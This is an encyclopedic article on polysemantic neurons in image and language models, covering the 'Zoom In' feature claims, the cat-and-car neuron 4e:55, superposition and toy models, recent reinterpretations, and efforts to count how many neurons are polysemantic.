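# Polysemantic neurons and the claim that neural networks are built from understandable features

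## The feature claim and the neuron that responds to cats and cars

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. One natural approach is to learn what each neuron detects and then follow the connections between neurons, which is easiest if each neuron detects only one thing.

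*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) is the best-known statement of the plan. It makes three claims: that networks are built from features, that features connect to form circuits, and that different networks learn much the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues modelled these on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues accepted that they could be wrong too, and called their own claims "deliberately speculative". Polysemantic neurons are a problem for the claim about features, and therefore for the claim about circuits.

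### Neurons, directions and pictures of what a neuron detects

A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each with hundreds of neurons. On a given input, every neuron outputs a single number, its activation. The neuron computes this by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding up the products and replacing a negative total with zero (a step known as ReLU). When the activation is large, the neuron "fires". A neuron that fires raises the total of a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses what a neuron detects. In an image network, the same neuron runs with the same weights at every position in the picture, so it responds to a cat in the corner as it would to one in the middle.

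A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as half of one plus half of another. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on the others.

To find out what a neuron detects, a researcher can collect the photographs that make it fire most, called its dataset examples. But things in photographs tend to appear together, so a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs might be responding to snouts, fur or lawns. Feature visualization avoids this problem by generating an image. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560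 such steps for most of their images. These steps alone produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing, so the researchers also jittered, rotated and rescaled the image a little at each step, which removes much of the noise.

They applied it to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the classifier that *Zoom In* later took its examples from. InceptionV1 learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection in which about a hundred categories are kinds of dog. It has around 10,000 neurons, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Its main layers run from 3a to 5b, and neurons in later layers detect more complex things. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows small textures for the neurons in 3a, parts of objects for those in 4b, and wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes for those in 4c. By 4e, the seventh of the nine layers,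 many neurons distinguish one animal species from another. The cat-and-car neuron is number 55 in that layer, so it is called 4e:55.

### What the essay claimed

Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are the fundamental unit of neural networks", "correspond to directions" and "can be rigorously studied and understood". Their original claim already allowed for polysemantic neurons. In a footnote, they defined a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. They explained that single neurons are often the most helpful thing to talk about, but that other combinations are sometimes more useful, "especially when neurons are 'polysemantic'".

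The researchers also hedged the claim. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they had come to believe that "the typical case" is a neuron, or in some cases another direction, that people can understand. Even an understandable neuron could be hard to work out at first. Some neurons in the early layers fire when one side of their patch of image has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons baffled the researchers until they saw that this contrast is a good way to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

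The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that turns an image into one number. By that definition every neuron is a feature, including 4e:55, and the claim would be empty. The claim therefore relies on a stricter term, the meaningful feature, which "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues were betting that a network's features are typically meaningful in this sense.

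The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons that detect curves, for which the paper gives seven kinds of evidence. Feature visualization produces images of curves, and both the photographs and the artificial drawings that excite the neurons contain curves. As a picture rotates, one neuron's response fades and the next neuron begins to fire. The incoming weights amount to a sensible procedure for finding curves, and the neurons that use the output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. The paper acknowledges that this evidence does not exclude a rare or weak response to something else.

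### Neuron 4e:55

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described neuron 4e:55 three years earlier, while fixing a weakness in their method. A single optimized picture shows one thing that strongly excites a neuron, but may miss others. They therefore optimized several pictures together and subtracted a penalty for similarity. For each picture, they recorded which neurons in a layer tend to fire together, which roughly captures the picture's style. The penalty grew with the cosine similarity between these records.

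In layer 4a, the single picture for neuron 143 looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. The varied pictures for neuron 9 in layer 5a showed several kinds of ball, which is still one idea, but those for neuron 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

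By 2020, the list of things the neuron responds to had changed to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, with cat legs replacing foxes. The change doesn't affect the puzzle about cars, but such a list is someone's interpretation of a set of pictures.

Olah and colleagues denied outright that the neuron responds to something cats and cars have in common. They wrote that the pictures optimized to excite it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Optimization adds what makes the neuron fire more, so if the neuron detected only, say, a smooth rounded outline, there would be no reason for whiskers to appear. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes a further check. If the common property were sleekness, snakes and ferrets should excite the neuron too, but according to the explainer, researchers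 who ran experiments of this sort found that only cats and cars did.

This is decent evidence. Olah and colleagues regarded feature visualization together with dataset examples as a strong argument by itself, since the first shows what causes the neuron to fire and the second can reveal another kind of stimulus. But these are only two of the seven tests that the curve detectors passed. The penalty for sameness is also known to sometimes make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in the pictures. That could hardly explain the cars in the dataset examples, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail of the images. The essay has no diagram of the weights coming into 4e:55, which might have shown whether its cat and car responses have separate sources. And the check for sleekness rules out only sleekness, not other common properties that nobody thought to try. According to the news report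 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard examples, and the proposed common property in this case is a V shape.

### When two responses count as one

Many neurons respond to things that look different without undermining the claim. The glossary defines a feature as multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated latent variables. A latent variable is a fact about the scene behind the pixels, such as whether it contains a dog. A pure feature responds to only one latent variable. So all polysemantic neurons are multifaceted, but a multifaceted neuron can still be pure.

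The essay's example of the harmless sort is a neuron that responds to dog heads seen from any side. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, with negative weights between them that sharpen the contrast. A later neuron has positive weights from both pathways. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Images of a left-facing and a right-facing spaniel share few pixels, but both show a dog's head. The wiring supports the view that the neuron detects dog heads, since the network works out the two cases separately and then merges them, when it could have used a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah also reports that, in an experiment on the separate pathways, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right.

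By the same test, the three things 4e:55 responds to reduce to two, cats and cars. A cat's face looks nothing like its legs, but the presence of a cat covers both, so that pair alone is no more troubling than the two views of the dog. The neuron is polysemantic because it also responds to cars.

Other cases are harder because the glossary does not define "unrelated". According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, some neurons in layer 4e react to several concepts, but the concepts usually look alike. One neuron reacts to satellite dishes and sombreros, another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. The sombrero neuron is pure if the latent variable is "wide shallow dish", but polysemantic if the variables are "antenna" and "hat". Looking harder at the pictures will not settle this, but it may help to examine the weights that determine how later layers use the neuron's output.

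### Why several meanings spoil the reading of weights

The case that polysemantic neurons damage the whole programme, and not just the tidiness of a catalogue, goes in four steps.

1. To explain a network is to read its circuits, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them.
2. In practice the features were mostly single neurons.
3. Some neurons carry several unrelated things.
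4. So a weight between two such neurons stands for many possible connections, and its value does not show which of them the network relies on.

Olah motivates the opening step by comparing a network to a program whose variables have all lost their definitions. The weights are the program's instructions, which can't be understood until we know what the variables stand for, but can then be surprisingly readable. For example, a neuron in layer 4c has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and wheel detectors at the bottom, so it is immediately clear that it detects cars.

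Step 2 describes a habit that the method does not strictly require. The glossary gives a formula for the weight between any two directions. Let *W* be the table of weights between two layers, with *W*ᵢⱼ the weight from neuron *i* in the earlier layer to neuron *j* in the later one. If *n*₁ is a direction in the earlier layer and *n*₂ a direction in the later one, both written as rows of numbers, the weight between them is *n*₁*W**n*₂ᵀ. This means multiplying each *W*ᵢⱼ by entry *i* of *n*₁ and entry *j* of *n*₂, then adding the results. If each direction is a single neuron, all the terms but one are zero, and the sum is *W*ᵢⱼ. Circuits between directions are therefore as easy to write down as circuits between neurons, but someone must first identify the directions, whereas the neurons are already given.

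Olah and colleagues support the last step with arithmetic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections, and nobody can consider them individually because the network has a single weight for all of them. Adding a third neuron with five meanings to the path raises the number to 125.

Suppose neuron A fires for wheels, dog snouts and printed letters, and neuron B, in the next layer, fires for cars, dogs and newspapers. The weight from A to B is 0.8. Three of the nine possible pairings make sense: wheels with cars, snouts with dogs, and letters with newspapers. But when A has an activation of 2, it adds 1.6 to B's total whatever made A fire. Training may have produced this weight because of cars alone, while other neurons activate B for dogs and newspapers, or the weight may serve all three. If the network is shown a shop sign, the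 letters make A fire, which adds 1.6 to B's total even though there is no car, dog or newspaper. If B doesn't fire, something must have cancelled the 1.6, perhaps a negative weight from a neuron that detects shop fronts. The meaning of the weight from A to B therefore depends partly on other weights, which may also come from polysemantic neurons.

Facets of one thing don't necessarily multiply the readings of a weight like this. A later neuron for "dog" can use the dog-head neuron's output the same way whichever direction the head faces, so one reading of the weight is enough. By the same rough test, the cat's face and legs count as one meaning for a later neuron that responds to cats, but as two for one that responds only to a face above a pair of legs.

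The 25 are candidates, and a real network may use only a few of them. Olah and colleagues thought one could still describe each case in which a polysemantic neuron fires and reason about its circuits "to some extent", but they called such neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda".

### Three versions of the claim

How much 4e:55 matters depends on which claim one has in mind, and people slide easily between three of them.

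The boldest version of the claim is that every neuron is a meaningful feature. One genuine polysemantic neuron refutes it, and Olah and colleagues used 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, to do so. They raised the idea that any neuron might yield a neat concept if studied seriously enough, and answered that "this is not the case". If 4e:55 turns out to detect a single shape, the most famous counterexample would fail, but defenders of this version would still have to answer the others.

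A more modest version holds that most neurons are meaningful features, which is close to what the essay means by the typical case. A single neuron can't refute this version; testing it requires a count. When Olah estimated that about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 were well understood, "typical" was still partly a forecast. Even if most neurons are meaningful features, that may not be enough for reading circuits. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five neurons are pure, meaning each represents a single feature, and that the rest are scattered at random. Then 64 percent of the weights connect two pure neurons, and about 41 percent of paths through four layers, the length of the dog-head circuit, contain only pure neurons.

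The essay actually claims that features are directions, and a polysemantic neuron can't refute that. In another invented example, a layer has just two neurons. A cat gives them the activations 1 and 0, and a car gives them 1 and 1. Neuron 1 fires for both, but neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, while neuron 2 alone picks out the car. Both features are directions, but only the car feature lines up with a neuron, even though the layer has enough neurons for both. A second LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes the general point that neurons can be polysemantic simply because the features do not line up with them. *Zoom In* instead explains polysemantic neurons in real networks by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

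This safety makes features harder to find, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons, which one can examine in full, but infinitely many directions. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether especially meaningful ones existed. Three years later the essay asserted that they do, but for layers with polysemantic neurons it offered only the hope of "unfolding" those neurons or of training networks that have none. Much of the field went on to use second networks that learn a set of features from the activations of the first. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this move to the apparent polysemanticity of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list polysemanticity as one of three reasons for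 moving away from neurons, though they have gone back to studying them.

A clean-looking picture is weak evidence that a direction is a feature of the network, because directions picked at random can look interpretable too. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found random directions in a layer to be about as meaningful as single neurons. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues later found neurons interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got a result in between, with random directions often looking interpretable, though less often than neurons did. The tests that used circuits give stronger evidence. They check whether the weights into a proposed direction compute the feature, whether later layers use it as expected, and whether changing those weights changes the network's behaviour in a way that researchers predicted beforehand.

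## Why one neuron would respond to unrelated things

Olah and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition. They thought a network fits in extra features by spreading them over neurons that mainly detect other features. Their evidence was one circuit in InceptionV1 that involves cars and dogs.

The circuit begins with the car detector in layer 4c, which responds to windows above wheels. Its signal goes to a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. One would expect that layer to have a car detector as well, because later layers still need information about the car and can only get it through that layer in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues took the mixing to mean that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had a pure car neuron and mixed its signal with other things afterwards. If it had never separated cars from dogs, the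 mixture might only show that the two are hard to separate.

Olah and colleagues thought that using dog detectors to represent cars as well saves neurons. The dog detectors are inactive when there is no dog in the picture, so a pattern of activity across several of them can represent a car, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. A later layer can use the pattern to distinguish a car from a dog. This only works if cars and dogs rarely appear together.

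### How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

To read a feature from a layer, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's weight in the feature's direction, then adds up the products. If two features lie at right angles, one doesn't affect the reading of the other. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other. But Olah and colleagues point out that it has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, provided the network can tolerate small errors.

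For example, in a layer of 500 neurons, a direction can be made by tossing a coin for each neuron to decide whether its weight is positive or negative. Two such directions have the same sign on about half of the neurons and opposite signs on the rest, so their overlap is close to zero. A standard bound on coin tosses shows that the layer has room for more than 70,000 of these directions, with every pair within 18 degrees of a right angle. A typical overlap is about 4.5 percent, so one active feature hardly disturbs the reading of another. But if 100 other features are active at once, the errors typically add up to about 45 percent of a feature's full strength.

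Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial data. The networks arranged their features in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The triangle is simple enough to work through by hand. It fits three features into two neurons by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
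- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings of A, B, C before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
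|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, the interference with B and C is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readings are exactly right. When A and B are active together, each weakens the other, and both readings fall to half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. A raises the first neuron's activation while B and C lower it, and B raises the second neuron's activation while C lowers it. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would therefore call both polysemantic.

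The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. Suppose that each feature is either fully present or absent, independently of the others, with probability *p*. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If the network drops C and always guesses its average value, the error is *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle has the smaller error whenever *p* is below one third, and at *p* = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks also switched to superposition abruptly, which they called a phase change.

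Toy networks show that superposition can happen and that training can produce it, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The triangle's two neurons, for example, act only as storage, and their activations can be negative because the ReLU comes only at the reading stage. A neuron in InceptionV1 has to compute as well as store, and its activation can't go below zero.

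### Two ideas that people often run together

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity researchers observe in neurons. Another is that the features don't line up with the neurons, in which case a researcher can choose new axes so that each feature has its own. This doesn't work under superposition. Three features in two dimensions can't each have their own axis, so the researcher has to look for more directions than there are neurons.

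Another possibility is that the neuron detects one thing that the researcher has not recognised. Cammarata argued this in October 2026 about both of the standard examples from InceptionV1.

### The standard examples reinterpreted

Cammarata and Olah found the car-and-dog circuit together in 2019. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". This is a serious objection, because storing a feature is useful only if a later neuron retrieves it. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind in the essay and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and that nobody is known to have published another.

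The supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, such as the front of a car or a dog looking into the lens, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the signal through the network and switch off parts of the circuit, and found that the signal continues into circuits for both cars and dogs. 高 explains that the neurons had looked like dog detectors because ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, so the optimization behind feature visualization tends to get stuck on dogs.

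Under superposition, a later neuron would respond to the exact pattern that stands for "car" and ignore the patterns that stand for dogs. On Cammarata's account, even if the signal continues into car circuits, it indicates only that something is facing the camera, and the later neurons need input from other neurons to identify the object. One could test this by checking whether the same pattern still activates the car circuits when the front-facing object is something else, such as a clock.

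Cammarata now interprets 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, as a detector of sharp V shapes that open outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), foxes' faces and rising flames also excite the neuron, while soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it. 高 adds that V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat excite it, and that balls and wheels suppress it. The team had changed the method by making the optimization follow how real photographs activate the network, and by looking for what suppresses the neuron most as well as what excites it most.

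The flames and water jets are the best evidence for the V, since a neuron for cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to either. But a V is a loose description, and it's easy to find one in a picture once you look for it. Someone who believes in superposition could reply that the neuron has more unrelated meanings than anyone had noticed. The V also fits some of the original observations badly. A cat's whiskers fan out, but the optimized pictures also contained furry legs and shiny car fronts, and neither fur nor shine has much to do with a V. 高 attributes the whiskers and fur to shortcuts in the optimization, which drew on the many animals in ImageNet. A fair test would use artificial drawings, as in the test that the curve detectors passed. If the neuron detects Vs, it should respond to a bare V on a blank background but not to a cat with a rounded outline.

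### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that seem polysemantic is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and spreads into neighbouring ones, then from those into others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. The first and last would seem unrelated to someone who saw only those two, but each step makes sense.

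A neuron might, for example, respond at first to yellow rapeseed flowers. It could then spread by colour to other yellow things, by shape to balls, and by setting to dogs in flower fields, and it might eventually respond to green broccoli. Because a chain with enough links can connect almost anything, a plausible story told afterwards is not enough. The order in which the responses appear is better evidence. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in 2021, in a little-noticed part of a paper on neurons that respond to both images and text. Since then, Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern has held up everywhere.

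Even if this is right, the problem with reading weights partly remains. Suppose the "diy" neuron has a positive weight to a neuron that predicts words about home repairs. That weight makes sense for "do it yourself", but not for a word that just happens to contain "iy". Cammarata still considers recursive generalization "much less concerning" than superposition, because researchers can try to trace how one meaning grew out of another. Under superposition, the network could have combined its features in many other ways that work almost as well, so researchers learn almost nothing from seeing which ones share a neuron.

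In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that language models with different designs and training share polysemantic structure, and concluded that superposition in these models "is NOT random". They describe the associations behind it as stable but not fully intelligible. This independently supports Cammarata's view that the groupings are not arbitrary, but gives less support to the idea that people can make sense of them. Superposition could also produce some agreement between models, since it favours combining things that rarely occur together, and much the same things will be rare in similar training data.

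### What happened when Cammarata retrained the network

Superposition and recursive generalization imply different things about a network with too few neurons. If a shortage makes networks combine unrelated things, smaller networks should do it more. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts. One neuron would respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

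DeepTech深科技 also describes a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. The retrained layer had neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, instead of neurons for curves at particular angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because superposition requires features that rarely occur together, and most photographs contain curves at many angles. Someone who believes in superposition might not have expected to find it in this layer.

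Kinds of car are a fairer test, because a photograph usually shows only one or two. But a neuron that responds to all cars can't distinguish a minivan from a sports car, which ImageNet labels separately. If a small network still tells them apart, it must be using combinations of neurons or weak activations that are easy to overlook, and superposition would also be found there. It would help to know how accurate the small networks are on such labels, and how much of that accuracy the coarse concepts can explain.

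Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata then retrained the network with architectural changes developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterward, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the network had been mixing concepts only because it had too few neurons, the mixtures should have remained.

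Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, could also explain this result. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern network as ConvNeXt, which has these connections. They let much of the information that later layers need bypass a layer, which would otherwise have to use its own neurons to pass it on. The changes may therefore have eased a shortage of neurons even though the number of neurons stayed the same. This is close to Cammarata's own diagnosis, that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow". But Cammarata also retrained the original design, which still had messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons that turned up. They had spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory", as recursive generalization predicts.

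Earlier work on InceptionV1 supports superposition instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a larger set of features from a layer's activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders splitting some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, as one would expect if those neurons held several features in superposition. But a sparse autoencoder can also divide one broad concept into narrower ones. It might well split a neuron that detects V shapes into one feature for cats' faces and another for the fronts of cars.

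Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. In the companion paper on language models, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, state that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". They also argue that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

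### Compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, expecting something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Transformers are the networks behind modern language models. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each piece of text. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Much of this computation happens in the layer's MLP block, whose hidden units are what people usually mean by neurons in a language model.

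One reason is that the stream's numbers have to be shared much more, because every layer writes to the same stream. Suppose the stream is 4,000 numbers wide and the model has 32 layers with 16,000 MLP neurons each. A single layer has four neurons for every number in the stream, but all the layers together have 512,000 neurons, or 128 for every number.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the triangle example, two active features are each read at half strength, and a network that computes with those readings passes the error on. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* covers the general problem of fitting many small networks into one too narrow to give each its own neurons. Computing in superposition over several layers adds more noise than just storing features in superposition. The network must keep this noise smaller than the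 signal, which limits how much it can compute. Linsefors considered whether a network could correct the errors as it goes, and thought this was probably not worthwhile.

One apparent example of MLP neurons computing in superposition is also doubtful. A small model seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and did better than it could have by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to the training task, which accidentally mixed the inputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

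Linsefors's remaining argument is that VPD, a method for breaking a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks performed many more operations than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more components. However, VPD could miss some components, which would weaken this evidence. Linsefors restricts the whole argument to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity has no need for compression anywhere.

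Linsefors's view might also explain why the idea of superposition began with InceptionV1. That network has no residual stream, so its neurons have to store information as well as compute with it, and any compression would have to happen in the neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which also fits this view.

But even if every neuron detected only one thing, not all the weights would be readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that neurons are polysemantic and point out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. Features with overlapping directions in the stream appear to be connected whether or not the model uses the connection. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections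 went unused over millions of words and word fragments, because the two features never fired together. Two neurons in different layers that each detect only one thing could likewise appear strongly connected, even if the connection plays no useful part in what the model does.

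## How many neurons are polysemantic

In 2023, a researcher at Anthropic rated neurons from a small language model and usually had no idea what they represented. In October 2026, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in a much larger model have one main function. These results come from different models and different ways of counting. The share of neurons found to be polysemantic depends on how weak an activation researchers count, what they accept as one concept and which data they show the network. It also depends on whether they judge a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the model's output.

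### How weak an activation counts

Suppose the fifty texts that activate a neuron most strongly are all legal contracts, while recipes and football reports activate it half as strongly. Someone who reads only the top fifty will call the neuron monosemantic.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), an early study of image networks, described neurons with logical formulas such as "water AND NOT river". The method uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the contents. It finds the areas where a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and compares them with the areas that match a formula. The score is the overlap divided by the total area covered by either. If the neuron is active on 100 squares, the formula matches 150 and 50 of these are shared, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

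Mu and Andreas found that many neurons in image classifiers detect abstract but coherent concepts, while others detect several unrelated things. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco pointed out that this method used only each neuron's highest activations, those above a threshold. They sorted each neuron's activations into several ranges and looked for a formula to describe each range.

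Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to avoid the same problem in language models. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They split the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One researcher then scored the intervals blind, with neurons mixed in among features that a sparse autoencoder had learned. The 14-point rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effect on the model's output.

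The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater had no hypothesis. The median interval for a feature scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The model also had only 512 neurons for every kind of text, so it may mix concepts more than a larger one would. Features, like neurons, fitted their explanations less well at weak activations.

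Giving every interval equal weight makes most sense if the model relies on weak activations as well as strong ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to pick a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent.

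Tigges and colleagues compared different neurons on the same token, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared one neuron's activations on different tokens. A neuron that fires at a third of its own maximum may still be among the strongest in its layer on that token, so Bricken and colleagues could not necessarily have ignored weak activations.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But the 97th percentile can be far below a neuron's highest activation. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and its activation stays below 1 on 97 percent of tokens. The top 3 percent then runs from 1 to 10, which covers nearly all of the upper ten intervals on Bricken's scale. Both studies could be right about such a neuron, because its top 3 percent of activations might have most of the effect and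 still be responses to several unrelated things.

The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. The table shows the results for dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

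| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons. The result for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested also depends on the rule for counting and ranking neurons. They kept 7.8 percent of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but left alone the shared expert, a group of neurons that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included that group, the share kept was about 18 percent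 of all active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 percent was enough.

None of these figures measures polysemanticity directly, since a neuron can fire rarely and still have several unrelated meanings. They are more relevant to whether people can understand circuits. Even if every neuron had one meaning, a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model might involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sparse autoencoders may not reduce that number, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

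### What counts as one concept

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues made an early count of the patterns that neurons in a language model respond to. They showed people the 25 pieces of text that most strongly activated each sampled neuron and asked them to note any pattern that occurred in at least three. People found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, but some of these may be related. For example, a neuron that responds to sentences that end in "kilometres" and to sentences about distance has two patterns but arguably one concept.

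The formulas of Mu and Andreas leave the same question open. "Cat OR car" would describe the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 whether or not the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, and a formula can only mention a V if someone has labelled the Vs in the pictures. The search for a formula can also make a neuron look more muddled than it is. According to *CoSy* (2024), the search starts with single concepts and gradually joins more to them with AND, OR and NOT, keeping a limited set of candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search can miss the formula that fits best.

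In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues began with features rather than neurons. They chose more than 100 features and trained simple classifiers to recognise each one from the activations of only a few neurons. They found much interpretable structure across seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. However, many neurons in early layers each fired for a large collection of unrelated n-grams (short sequences of tokens). Based on the weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers appear to use superposition much more than the rest, a difference that a single percentage for a whole model can hide.

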